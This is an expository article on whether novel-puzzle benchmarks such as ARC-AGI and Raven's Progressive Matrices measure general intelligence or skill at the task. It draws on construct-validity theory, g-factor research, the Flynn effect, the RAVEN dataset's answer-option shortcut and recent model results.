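# What novel-puzzle benchmarks measure: general intelligence or skill at the task

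## General ability, trained skill and test validity

Novel-puzzle benchmarks compare people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the same unfamiliar puzzles. Their designers want scores to reflect general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn new things, so they look for puzzles that nobody can answer from memory. The best-known AI example is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with puzzles made of colored grids. A similar, older test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test that psychologists have given to people since the 1930s. AI systems now match or beat people on some of these tests, and researchers disagree about whether this shows general intelligence or only skill at the puzzles.

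In a small invented puzzle, the solver sees three examples of a row of colored tiles turning into a single tile. Red, blue, red, red becomes blue; yellow, yellow, white becomes white; and blue, green, blue, blue, blue becomes green. The solver then has to name the tile that green, green, green, red, green becomes. The answer is red, the color that occurs only once.

Three test-takers give that answer. The first has never seen a puzzle of this sort and works out the rule from the examples. The second has practiced on thousands of tile puzzles and knows that most of them depend on counting, position or symmetry, so she tries counting and finishes in seconds. The third is a ten-line program that counts the colors and returns the rarest, written by someone who knew the puzzle type in advance. All three get full marks and would do so again on twenty more rows.

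A newcomer's score is some evidence that she could solve other unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, since she has just solved one. The score of a program written to return the rarest color is no such evidence, because it would return the rarest color even if the puzzle were about sorting tiles. Its author did whatever learning took place. A practiced solver's score is harder to interpret, because it would be the same whether she learns everything quickly or needed thousands of puzzles to reach the level the newcomer reached in a minute. Large AI models resemble the practiced solver more than the other two, and their scores are harder still to interpret because outsiders rarely know what the models practiced on.

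The same score can therefore be read as evidence of a general capacity to learn (the ability reading) or of competence at this kind of task, however the test-taker acquired it (the skill reading). The skill reading is the weaker claim and holds for all three solvers. The ability reading goes further and needs separate evidence. Most disputes over novel-puzzle benchmarks are about this stronger claim, since hardly anyone denies that a system scoring 90 percent can solve the puzzles.

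### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Some of the disagreement is about what general intelligence means. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This follows Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The reasoning is that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill a test requires. By this definition, a high score is evidence of intelligence only if the test-taker is new to the task, so a score means little without some account of what the test-taker knew and practiced beforehand.

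Other researchers, including Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), put breadth first. *A Definition of AGI* evaluates whether an AI has at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities based on about a century of test data. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent overall, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. One of the ten abilities is solving new problems on the spot, which has five parts: finding a rule from examples, deduction, planning, adaptation and reasoning about other minds. GPT-5 earned seven of ten points for this ability and none for storing long-term memories. Even if tile puzzles measure general ability rather than trained skill, a perfect score on them would raise such a total only a little.

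Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind also name ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), but their headings include attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues have headings for mathematics and general knowledge. Both groups started from human psychology and arrived at different lists, which suggests that much room for choice remains. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile instead of a single total. For each faculty, evaluators would place the system within the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, argues that the psychometric approach uses a theory of human abilities that originated independently of AI, but that the adaptation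 of the tests, the weights and the pass mark are later choices that need disclosure.

The economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For some years the term had financial consequences, because under an AGI clause Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), recounts 2024 press reports that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025 an independent panel was to verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 new terms apparently ended the clause. In the same week, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restated the company's mission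 of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

ARC Prize considers automating work a useful goal but not a measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also set economic value aside, and caution that their score does not directly predict automation. Someone who holds the economic definition has reason to care about the tile puzzle only if those who do well on it also do well at work. Whether they do is an empirical question that careful puzzle design cannot settle.

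### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. An employer who uses a block-fitting test to pick workers can compare the scores with the workers' later output. Nobody can check an intelligence test this way, because there is no agreed independent measure of intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) describes what investigators should do in such cases. It uses "construct" to mean a postulated attribute assumed to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

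Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating, but it does if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for other correlations. Scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful shocks, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety can explain all of these results, while the ambition theory cannot easily do so. They called the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs its "nomological network", without which an investigator has nothing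 to test.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to report the degree to which a test is valid. For example, suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36 percent, is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent, and further studies could narrow the range.

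Two of Cronbach and Meehl's remarks apply to puzzle benchmarks. The first, which follows the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, is about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school as well as the score, the test still has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only test-taking, the test is a poor measure. By the same reasoning, training a model on puzzles does not by itself refute the ability reading. We also need to know whether the training helped with new problems of other kinds. The second remark is that a person who rejects the theory behind a test cannot accept its validation. A defender of the breadth definition would therefore have no reason to call a puzzle score a measure of general intelligence, even given excellent evidence that it tracks learning efficiency.

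Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later drew these ideas together in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself, because scores depend on the people responding and the setting as well as on the questions. It may therefore be sound to read the newcomer's answer to the tile puzzle as a sign of learning ability, even though reading the program's answer that way is plainly wrong. For the same reason, decades of evidence about what a puzzle measures in people does not automatically apply to machines.

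Messick named two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. It may also measure things that have nothing to do with the construct. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history exam is so wordy that weak readers fail it. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading exam in which some musicians happen to get a piece they have practiced. Critics of AI benchmarks often suspect that systems score too high because they have trained on the test material, while defenders of AI systems often argue that irrelevant difficulties make scores too low. Messick warned that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test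 of a broader construct that includes communication.

Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, treated validation as an argument in two steps: state the claims that a proposed use of the scores depends on, then evaluate each of them. In one example that Messick discusses, Kane identified seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. For a puzzle benchmark, the claims might be that the system solved these puzzles, that it would solve others of the same kind, that it would also solve unfamiliar problems of different kinds, and that it would do so because it learns from few examples. Interpreting a high score as skill at the task requires only the first two claims. Interpreting it as general ability also requires the last two, which the score supports much less.

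Of the several kinds of evidence for those links, test content is the most obvious. A puzzle set that requires knowledge of English or chess favors people who have studied them, so ARC Prize restricts its puzzles to core knowledge priors, which are basic assumptions about things like objects and number that humans are thought to have from early infancy. The content also has to cover enough of the construct, and twenty puzzles about finding the odd tile in a row would all measure nearly the same thing.

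Investigators can also study how test-takers reach their answers. Messick mentions think-aloud protocols, eye movements and response times. Errors are useful evidence too. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score no longer means they are weak at mathematics. With the tile puzzle, a tester could ask each solver to write down the rule.

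Another way to check validity is to compare scores across tests. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and less strongly with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant evidence). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to mathematics, where the results of several benchmarks should converge if they all measure mathematical reasoning. For the claim that puzzle scores reflect general ability, the informative comparison is with tasks that look nothing like the puzzles.

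A tester can change details of a puzzle that don't affect its rule, for example by replacing the colored tiles with letters or moving the odd tile to the front of the row. A solver who has grasped the rule should do about as well as before. If the score drops sharply, either the solver was relying on the feature that changed or the new format added a difficulty of its own. Telling these apart usually takes another experiment.

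### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a test-taker does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a fourth solver of the tile puzzle adopts the rule "give the tile that differs from the first one". The rule fits all three examples and gives the correct answer, red, on the test row. On the row red, green, green, green, green, where the odd tile comes first, it wrongly gives green. This solver can pass the test without having the idea of a color that occurs once. A color-blind solver may have that idea and still fail because he can't tell the red and green tiles apart.

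Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, applied the distinction to puzzles closely related to ARC-AGI. They collected the rules that AI models and people gave along with their answers. Accuracy alone tended to overstate the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the puzzles were presented as text and understate it when they were presented as images.

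Researchers can disagree about how much the route to an answer should count. Burnell and colleagues deliberately define their faculties by what a system can accomplish and take no position on the mechanism. Beger and colleagues describe an unintended rule that fits the examples as a mismatch with the abstractions the puzzles were designed to elicit, rather than as incorrect. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a flaw in how a solver works can also limit what it can accomplish. The fourth solver's shortcut, for example, would give a wrong answer if the test included a row with the odd tile in front. A shortcut that gave correct answers under every such variation would be harder to fault, because the objection would have to rest on a definition of general intelligence that includes thinking in humanlike concepts, and not all definitions do.

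### Reviews of validity in AI benchmarks

AI researchers came to these ideas fairly late. In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized general-purpose benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Later reviewers still cite the paper for its complaint that benchmark designers often don't fully specify the concept they want to measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the AI debate about general intelligence has largely not drawn on the literature on human intelligence testing, which does define the term.

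The largest review is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles and answered 21 questions about each. A second reading of 46 articles gave an agreement score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the judgments are usable but rough.

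Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Counting the articles that gave no definition, about 59 percent of the benchmarks lacked an agreed one. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted generously, accepting, for instance, an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The benchmark was compared with others for similar abilities in 35.2 percent of the articles, 32.4 percent included a human baseline, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3 percent, all the questions came from whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0 percent, some did.

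*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review's figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because Bean and colleagues recorded what authors reported, and a test may be sound even if its authors report no validity evidence. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which they judge generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. However, scores drop significantly on newly written problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into training data, and Bean and colleagues want more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The question of whether a score reflects trained skill or general ability therefore also arises for a benchmark that nobody presents as an intelligence test.

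Reviews of content coverage suggest that benchmarks underrepresent some capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage and performance reliability for 31.2 percent, while no question addressed self-replication or evading human oversight. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and the risk that developers game the tests.

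For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped for saturation or formatting problems. They tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, they often do not. The researchers also tried to predict which questions a model would get right, using either one ability estimate shared by a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities in these models, the mixed pairs should have improved the most.

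The finding matters for novel puzzles, which are meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, separately from learned knowledge. It could support the case for or against them. Reasoning and knowledge may not be separate abilities in current models, in which case a puzzle score would add little to the results of other tests. Or ordinary reasoning benchmarks may depend too much on knowledge, which is the fault puzzle designers hope to correct.

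Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Two tests may therefore agree because they require answers in the same format. The study did not control for a single general dimension of model ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks. Such a dimension would resemble the g factor in human testing, the statistical factor that summarizes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It could also arise simply because models with more training do better at most things, and correlations among scores cannot show which explanation is right.

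## Raven's matrices: a puzzle test of human general intelligence

The British psychologist John C. Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. The test uses no words, which suited it to children, elderly people and patients who struggle with language. Several Western armies also adopted it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chollet drew on it when he designed the first ARC puzzles. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether its scores reflect general ability or skill at matrices, so they have far more evidence on the question than AI researchers have for any newer puzzle.

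### A matrix problem, step by step

Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right cell empty. The test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options. The grid below shows such a problem in words. It is modeled on an example in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), a detailed study of how people solve the test.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
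|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | diamond, dark vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | square, clear horizontal line | triangle, dark horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | triangle, striped slanted line | diamond, clear slanted line | ? |

A solver might start by comparing neighboring cells in the top row. The shape and the line's texture change from cell to cell, while the line stays vertical. The second row has the same three shapes and three textures in a different order, and its lines are all horizontal. This suggests that every row contains one of each shape, one of each texture and a single line direction. The third row has slanted lines and lacks a square and a dark line, so the answer is a square with a dark slanted line. Some wrong options fit only part of the pattern, so a solver who noticed the shapes but not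 the lines might pick a square with a clear line.

This is one of the easiest kinds of problem in the test. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule account for almost all the problems they examined in the Advanced version, which is meant for more able adults. Two of them appear above: a value that stays constant along a row, and three values that each occur once per row. The third is a steady increase or decrease, such as one, two and then three black squares. In the fourth, adding the first two figures in a row, or subtracting one from the other, produces the third figure. In the fifth, which is more abstract, a figure appears in only two of a row's three cells, and the solver has to accept that it has no counterpart in the remaining one.

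### The g factor

Raven was a student of Charles Spearman, who had found that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, even when the tests seem to have little in common. These invented correlations show the pattern:

| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
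| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

In 1904 Spearman proposed that every test measures one general factor, g, plus a factor specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific factors are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the correlations. Multiplying the matrices test's correlations with number series and vocabulary, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of the matrices loading, because the other two loadings cancel out, so the matrices loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.5 for digit span. In this example g accounts for 64 percent of the variation in matrices scores and an average of about 44 percent across the four tests. In real test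 batteries the average is usually 40 to 50 percent.

The theory can be proved wrong, because it implies that if we split four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations, the product will be the same however we pair them. In the table, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Real data never fit this exactly, so researchers now estimate the factor by computer and calculate how well it fits, as van der Ven and Gremmen explain. Even a good fit does not show what g is. Spearman considered whether it was general intelligence, the power of attention or mental energy, but he could never rule out that many unidentified factors were working together.

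Raven's owes its standing partly to its place in analyses like these. Carpenter and colleagues reprint a map based on the test results of 241 high school students, in which tests with strongly correlated scores lie close together. Simple tests lie around the edge, in separate verbal, numerical and spatial groups. Raven's is near the center with other complex reasoning tests, including some made of letters or numbers. This is the kind of convergent evidence needed to interpret Raven's as a test of general ability. If it measured only skill with shapes, it should be among the spatial tests.

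Some psychologists have called Raven's a pure measure of general intelligence, or g. Gignac (2015), in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence*, points out that such a test should correlate very highly with g, share nothing extra with any narrower group of tests, and have almost no reliable variation of its own. In three large samples, Gignac found that g accounted for only about 50 percent of the variation in Raven's scores (a loading of about 0.7). Another 10 percent was shared with other tests of fluid intelligence. About 25 percent was reliable but specific to Raven's, and the rest was presumably random error.

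Gignac concluded that Raven's is an unremarkable measure of g and advised researchers not to rely on it alone. The 25 percent of variance specific to Raven's means that some people are consistently better at matrices than their other test results would predict. So even among people, who mostly take the test without training, part of the score reflects something like skill at matrices.

### How people solve the problems

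Raven's scores correlate with scores on other tests, but the correlations don't explain why. To find out, Carpenter and colleagues had 12 students talk aloud through 34 problems while a camera tracked their eyes. Another 22 students solved problems silently and then explained the rules they had used. Everyone worked in small steps, comparing pairs of cells, going back over the same row repeatedly and describing one rule at a time, often with several seconds between rules.

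The students differed in how well they handled several rules at once. In the first group, the error rate was 6 percent on problems with a single rule of steady increase or decrease and 29 percent on those with a single rule of three values per row. The error rate rose to 66 percent when a problem had three rules of the second type. The number of rules in a problem, not counting constant ones, explained 57 percent of the variation in error rates.

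Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two computer programs to test their account. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, as many as the median student. It failed mainly on problems that involved several rules at once or where it was unclear which figures belonged together. BETTERAVEN added the fifth rule type, a better method of matching figures, and a component that sets goals, keeps track of them and backs up when a hypothesis fails. It solved 32 problems, about as many as the best student. On this account, high scorers differ from average ones in how abstract a relation they can find and how many goals they can keep in mind.

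If Raven's is hard partly because it requires keeping track of goals, people who make more errors on it should also make more errors on other tasks that require this. The researchers tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a standard strategy, so that performance would depend mostly on keeping track of nested subgoals rather than on finding a method. Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's, nearly as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's. Among the 34 students with Raven's scores of 20 or more, the correlation was 0.57. The two tasks look nothing alike, so this is good evidence that Raven's measures something broader than skill at matrices. It is less clear that the broader ability is the ability to learn, since the students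 were applying a strategy they had been taught.

### What score gains say about the score

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the 20th century in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, and the gains on Raven's were among the largest. British children gained about 14 IQ points on it between 1942 and 2008, and Dutch military conscripts gained about 21 points between 1952 and 1982. If Raven's scores reflect general ability, the Dutch gain should mean that the average conscript of 1952 had less general ability than about nine in ten of those tested 30 years later, which few psychologists believe.

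If the rise in scores were a rise in g, tests with high g loadings should show the largest gains. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier's *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* found small to modest negative correlations between g loadings and score gains in two Dutch test batteries. Their later meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), combined 11 datasets covering 16,663 people and found a correlation of −0.38.

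The pattern is stronger when the same people take a test twice. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies of retesting, with 26,990 participants. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −1.00, so scores rose least on the tests that measured g best. The paper also examined South African data on people trained on Raven's itself. After the training, the items measured g less well, and people who started with low g gained more than those who started with high g.

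Because this method compares tests with one another, it can show that g does not explain which tests gained most, but it cannot rule out a small rise in g hidden by larger gains in specific skills. However, g also fails to account for practice gains in analyses that model the common factor directly. Practice probably improves mostly what is specific to a test, so a practiced person's score is a poorer guide to how that person would do on other tasks.

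Flynn thought the gains across generations were real, and compared mental skills to the events of a decathlon. Good sprinters tend to be good jumpers too, so results in the events correlate. But if a whole generation trains only for the sprint, its sprint times improve while its jumps stay the same. In his view, modern schooling and work had taught people to reason about abstract categories and hypothetical cases, a habit that raises scores on Raven's. On this account, the gains show an improvement in reasoning but not in general intelligence.

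There is also some evidence that the same score means different things in different generations. Among people with equal totals, those born around 1940 had worked out more of the rules than those born around 1990. The younger group must have earned some of their points another way, perhaps through how they chose among the options. A test can therefore rank people well within each generation but give misleading comparisons between generations.

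A third kind of gain comes from training something other than matrices. If Raven's depends on holding goals in working memory, exercising working memory might raise scores. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people improved on matrix tests after practicing a working-memory task. They had to follow two streams of items at once and signal whenever an item matched the one a set number of steps earlier. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues repeated the training over 20 sessions and added a control group that practiced visual search. People got much better at the task they had practiced, but not at any test of fluid intelligence.

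Jaeggi's group replied in 2015 with a meta-analysis that found a small average benefit, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Critics answered that most of the benefit disappears when the control group also does demanding training. Many of the studies measured the outcome with a single matrix test, so even a real gain could come entirely from the part of the score that is specific to matrices.

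### The RAVEN dataset and its shortcut

Computer programs have solved matrices for decades, but the early ones were closer to special-purpose solvers than to general intelligence. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a computer-generated set of 70,000 matrix problems in seven layouts, which was large enough to train neural networks. Within two years several networks scored above 90 percent, while people average a little over 80 percent.

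RAVEN's software made each wrong option by changing a single attribute of the correct answer. A solver could therefore find the answer without looking at the grid, by picking the most common value of each attribute among the options. For the problem above, the options might have been a square with a dark slanted line (the correct answer), two with a different shape, two with a different texture and three with a different line direction. Six of the eight would then show a square, six would have a dark line and five would have the correct slant.

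In 2021 Sheng Hu and colleagues trained networks on only the eight answer options. One network got about 94 percent right, where guessing would give 12.5 percent. They then built a repaired dataset, I-RAVEN, using a new generation method to avoid such shortcuts (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, *I-RAVEN-X*, 2025). The method varies the options evenly, so that no value is more common than its alternative. On I-RAVEN, the network that saw only the options fell to about 14 percent. Leading networks that saw the whole problem scored about half as well as before, which suggests that they too had relied on the shortcut.

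For a time, a model could score above the human average on a Raven's-style test without reasoning about the matrices. This is an extreme case of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. It no longer happens, because developers of today's general-purpose models do not train them on RAVEN's options in this way.

Even with the shortcut removed, it was unclear what a score meant. Camposampiero and colleagues described I-RAVEN problems in text and then made them larger, with ten columns instead of three and attribute values up to 1,000 instead of 10. On attributes governed by arithmetic rules, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 73.6 to 8.4 percent. A person who had understood that "the first two add up to the third" would find the longer version tedious but would still understand it. The accuracy of OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini fell much less, from 86.1 to 60.1 percent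 at its high setting. With irrelevant attributes and uncertain values added, o3-mini solved just 17 percent of the problems at its medium setting.

### How recent models do

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tested 21 models that accept images on newly assembled puzzles, including matrices. One set uses abstract shapes and the other uses pictures of real objects. These are the percentages of matrix problems solved:

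| | Abstract shapes | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1 | 86.3 |
| Average of 17 older or smaller models | 28.9 | 46.0 |
| People | 88.3 | 96.7 |

The best model scored about three points below people on the abstract matrices, a difference that means little because each human figure comes from only 60 answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points higher with real objects than with abstract shapes, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower with real objects. The two sets contain different problems, and people also found the real objects easier, so some of the gap may come from difficulty. Still, if the puzzles measured only reasoning about relations, GPT-5.6 Sol should not rank first of the three recent models with abstract shapes and last with real objects.

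This is partly because models differ in how accurately they recognize what is in an image. In a further test with real-object puzzles, five models had to describe each puzzle before answering. The share of accurate descriptions ranged from 12 percent for a small open model to 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even the strongest models got 9 to 12 percent of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly, so poor vision does not explain all the errors.

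Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models both RAVEN images and new text matrices, whose cells contain strings of characters instead of figures. The models did better on text than on images, and the best matched or exceeded people on the text version. People solved about 43 percent of the text matrices, roughly half their usual rate on the images. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with images comes from the models rather than the task. The matrix results alone don't establish this, because the text problems use different rules, such as an even number of vowels, and may be harder for people. Their test of spatial working memory is stronger evidence because it used the same task in both formats. The format made no significant difference to people, while the models did worse with images.

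### Whether validity for people carries over to machines

The evidence that Raven's measures general intelligence comes almost entirely from differences between people. A g loading summarizes how scores vary together in a population, so it doesn't reflect anything that all its members share. For example, nobody could solve the problems without being able to see squares, but nearly everyone who takes Raven's can see them, so this ability explains almost none of the variation in scores.

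Neither of the programs that Carpenter and colleagues built could see. People described the figures beforehand, and the researchers entered the descriptions by hand. They argued that this did not matter for explaining individual differences, because the students had no trouble perceiving the figures. That argument is sound for people, but perception is one of the largest differences among current models. A low score that would indicate weak reasoning in a student may indicate poor vision in a model. The human research gives no guidance on telling the two apart, because researchers never needed to do so with people.

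When a student does well on Raven's, we can infer something about her other abilities because other people with the same score have tended to have those abilities. This inference also assumes that she resembles those people in how she solves the problems and in how little she has practiced. The assumption fails for FAIRAVEN, which equaled the median student in 1990 with 121 condition-and-action rules but could do nothing except solve matrices. It was presented as a theory of how students think, with no claim that it had a student's intelligence.

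Today's large models, unlike FAIRAVEN and the networks trained on RAVEN, were not built for a particular test, which removes the suspicion that someone wrote the answers into the program. A defender of the test could fairly argue that any system that solves unfamiliar matrices has some fluid intelligence by definition. But the matrices may not have been unfamiliar. Matrix problems are all over the internet, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who took some of their abstract puzzles from public exams and altered them, say they cannot rule out that models had seen the originals. Among people, a single earlier sitting is enough to raise scores without raising g, and a model may have had the equivalent of thousands of sittings.

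The validity of Raven's for machines therefore has to be established with evidence from machines, starting with whether their matrix scores predict anything else. In an early result from Haznitrama and colleagues, models' scores on the RAVEN images had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average performance on general AI benchmarks. In the six models that also had ARC-AGI-2 scores, the two puzzle scores correlated 0.87. Both figures are imprecise because so few models were tested. But in people, Raven's scores correlate with scores on a wide range of mental tests, while in these models the image version seems to be related mainly to another visual puzzle.

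## ARC-AGI-1: intelligence defined as efficient learning of new skills

A machine's high score on matrix puzzles is hard to interpret, partly because outsiders don't know how much practice it had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for practice and built-in knowledge. He published it with 1,000 colored-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The puzzles were later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks, and are now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder versions have followed. The definition and the puzzles should be assessed separately, because the definition could be sound even if the puzzles don't measure what it describes.

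### How priors and data buy skill

People need general abilities such as memory, planning and concentration to become chess champions, so many early AI researchers expected that a machine able to play at that level would be generally intelligent too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Its engineers had turned chess into a search problem for the machine to run. According to Chollet, a human champion's skill is evidence of intelligence because the champion had to acquire it, while Deep Blue's skill is mainly evidence of its engineers' intelligence.

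Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. With enough recorded games, a program can usually find a good move just by looking up the most similar past position. Chollet's example of heavy training is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

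People who test human intelligence can mostly ignore this problem, because humans start with similar brains and no one can practice for 45,000 years. Machines can differ enormously in both starting knowledge and amount of practice, so Chollet wanted testers to control for both.

### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet ranked systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A tic-tac-toe program that stores the right move for every position does not generalize at all. An image classifier that recognizes cats in new photographs shows local generalization, because it can handle new cases of a known task if it has seen many similar ones. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee, a test suggested by the Apple co-founder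 Steve Wozniak. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet named humans, and possibly some other animals, as the only examples.

Chollet did not extend the scale to every possible task, because he doubted that human intelligence is general in that sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, for example, but poor at finding the longest one. He attributed such differences to what evolution prepared people for, and argued that a useful test must specify its range of tasks, which in practice will center on human ones.

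He also distinguished situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. The ten-line program that returns the rarest tile color can handle rows it has never seen, so it generalizes in a narrow sense, but only within the type of puzzle its programmer had in mind. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, requires a system to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered. This standard matters for machine learning too, because developers choose a model's design and training data with particular tasks in mind.

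### The formula

Chollet expressed the definition mathematically. During training, a system receives a sequence of situations and feedback, which he called a curriculum. The system then produces a program for doing the task, and a tester evaluates the program on further situations. Chollet attributed intelligence to the system that produced the program, and only skill to the program itself.

Chollet used algorithmic complexity to put priors, experience and difficulty on one scale. The algorithmic complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The complexity of a task's solution is the length of the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard. Much of the information in that program may already be in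 the system when training starts, and more may come from the training data.

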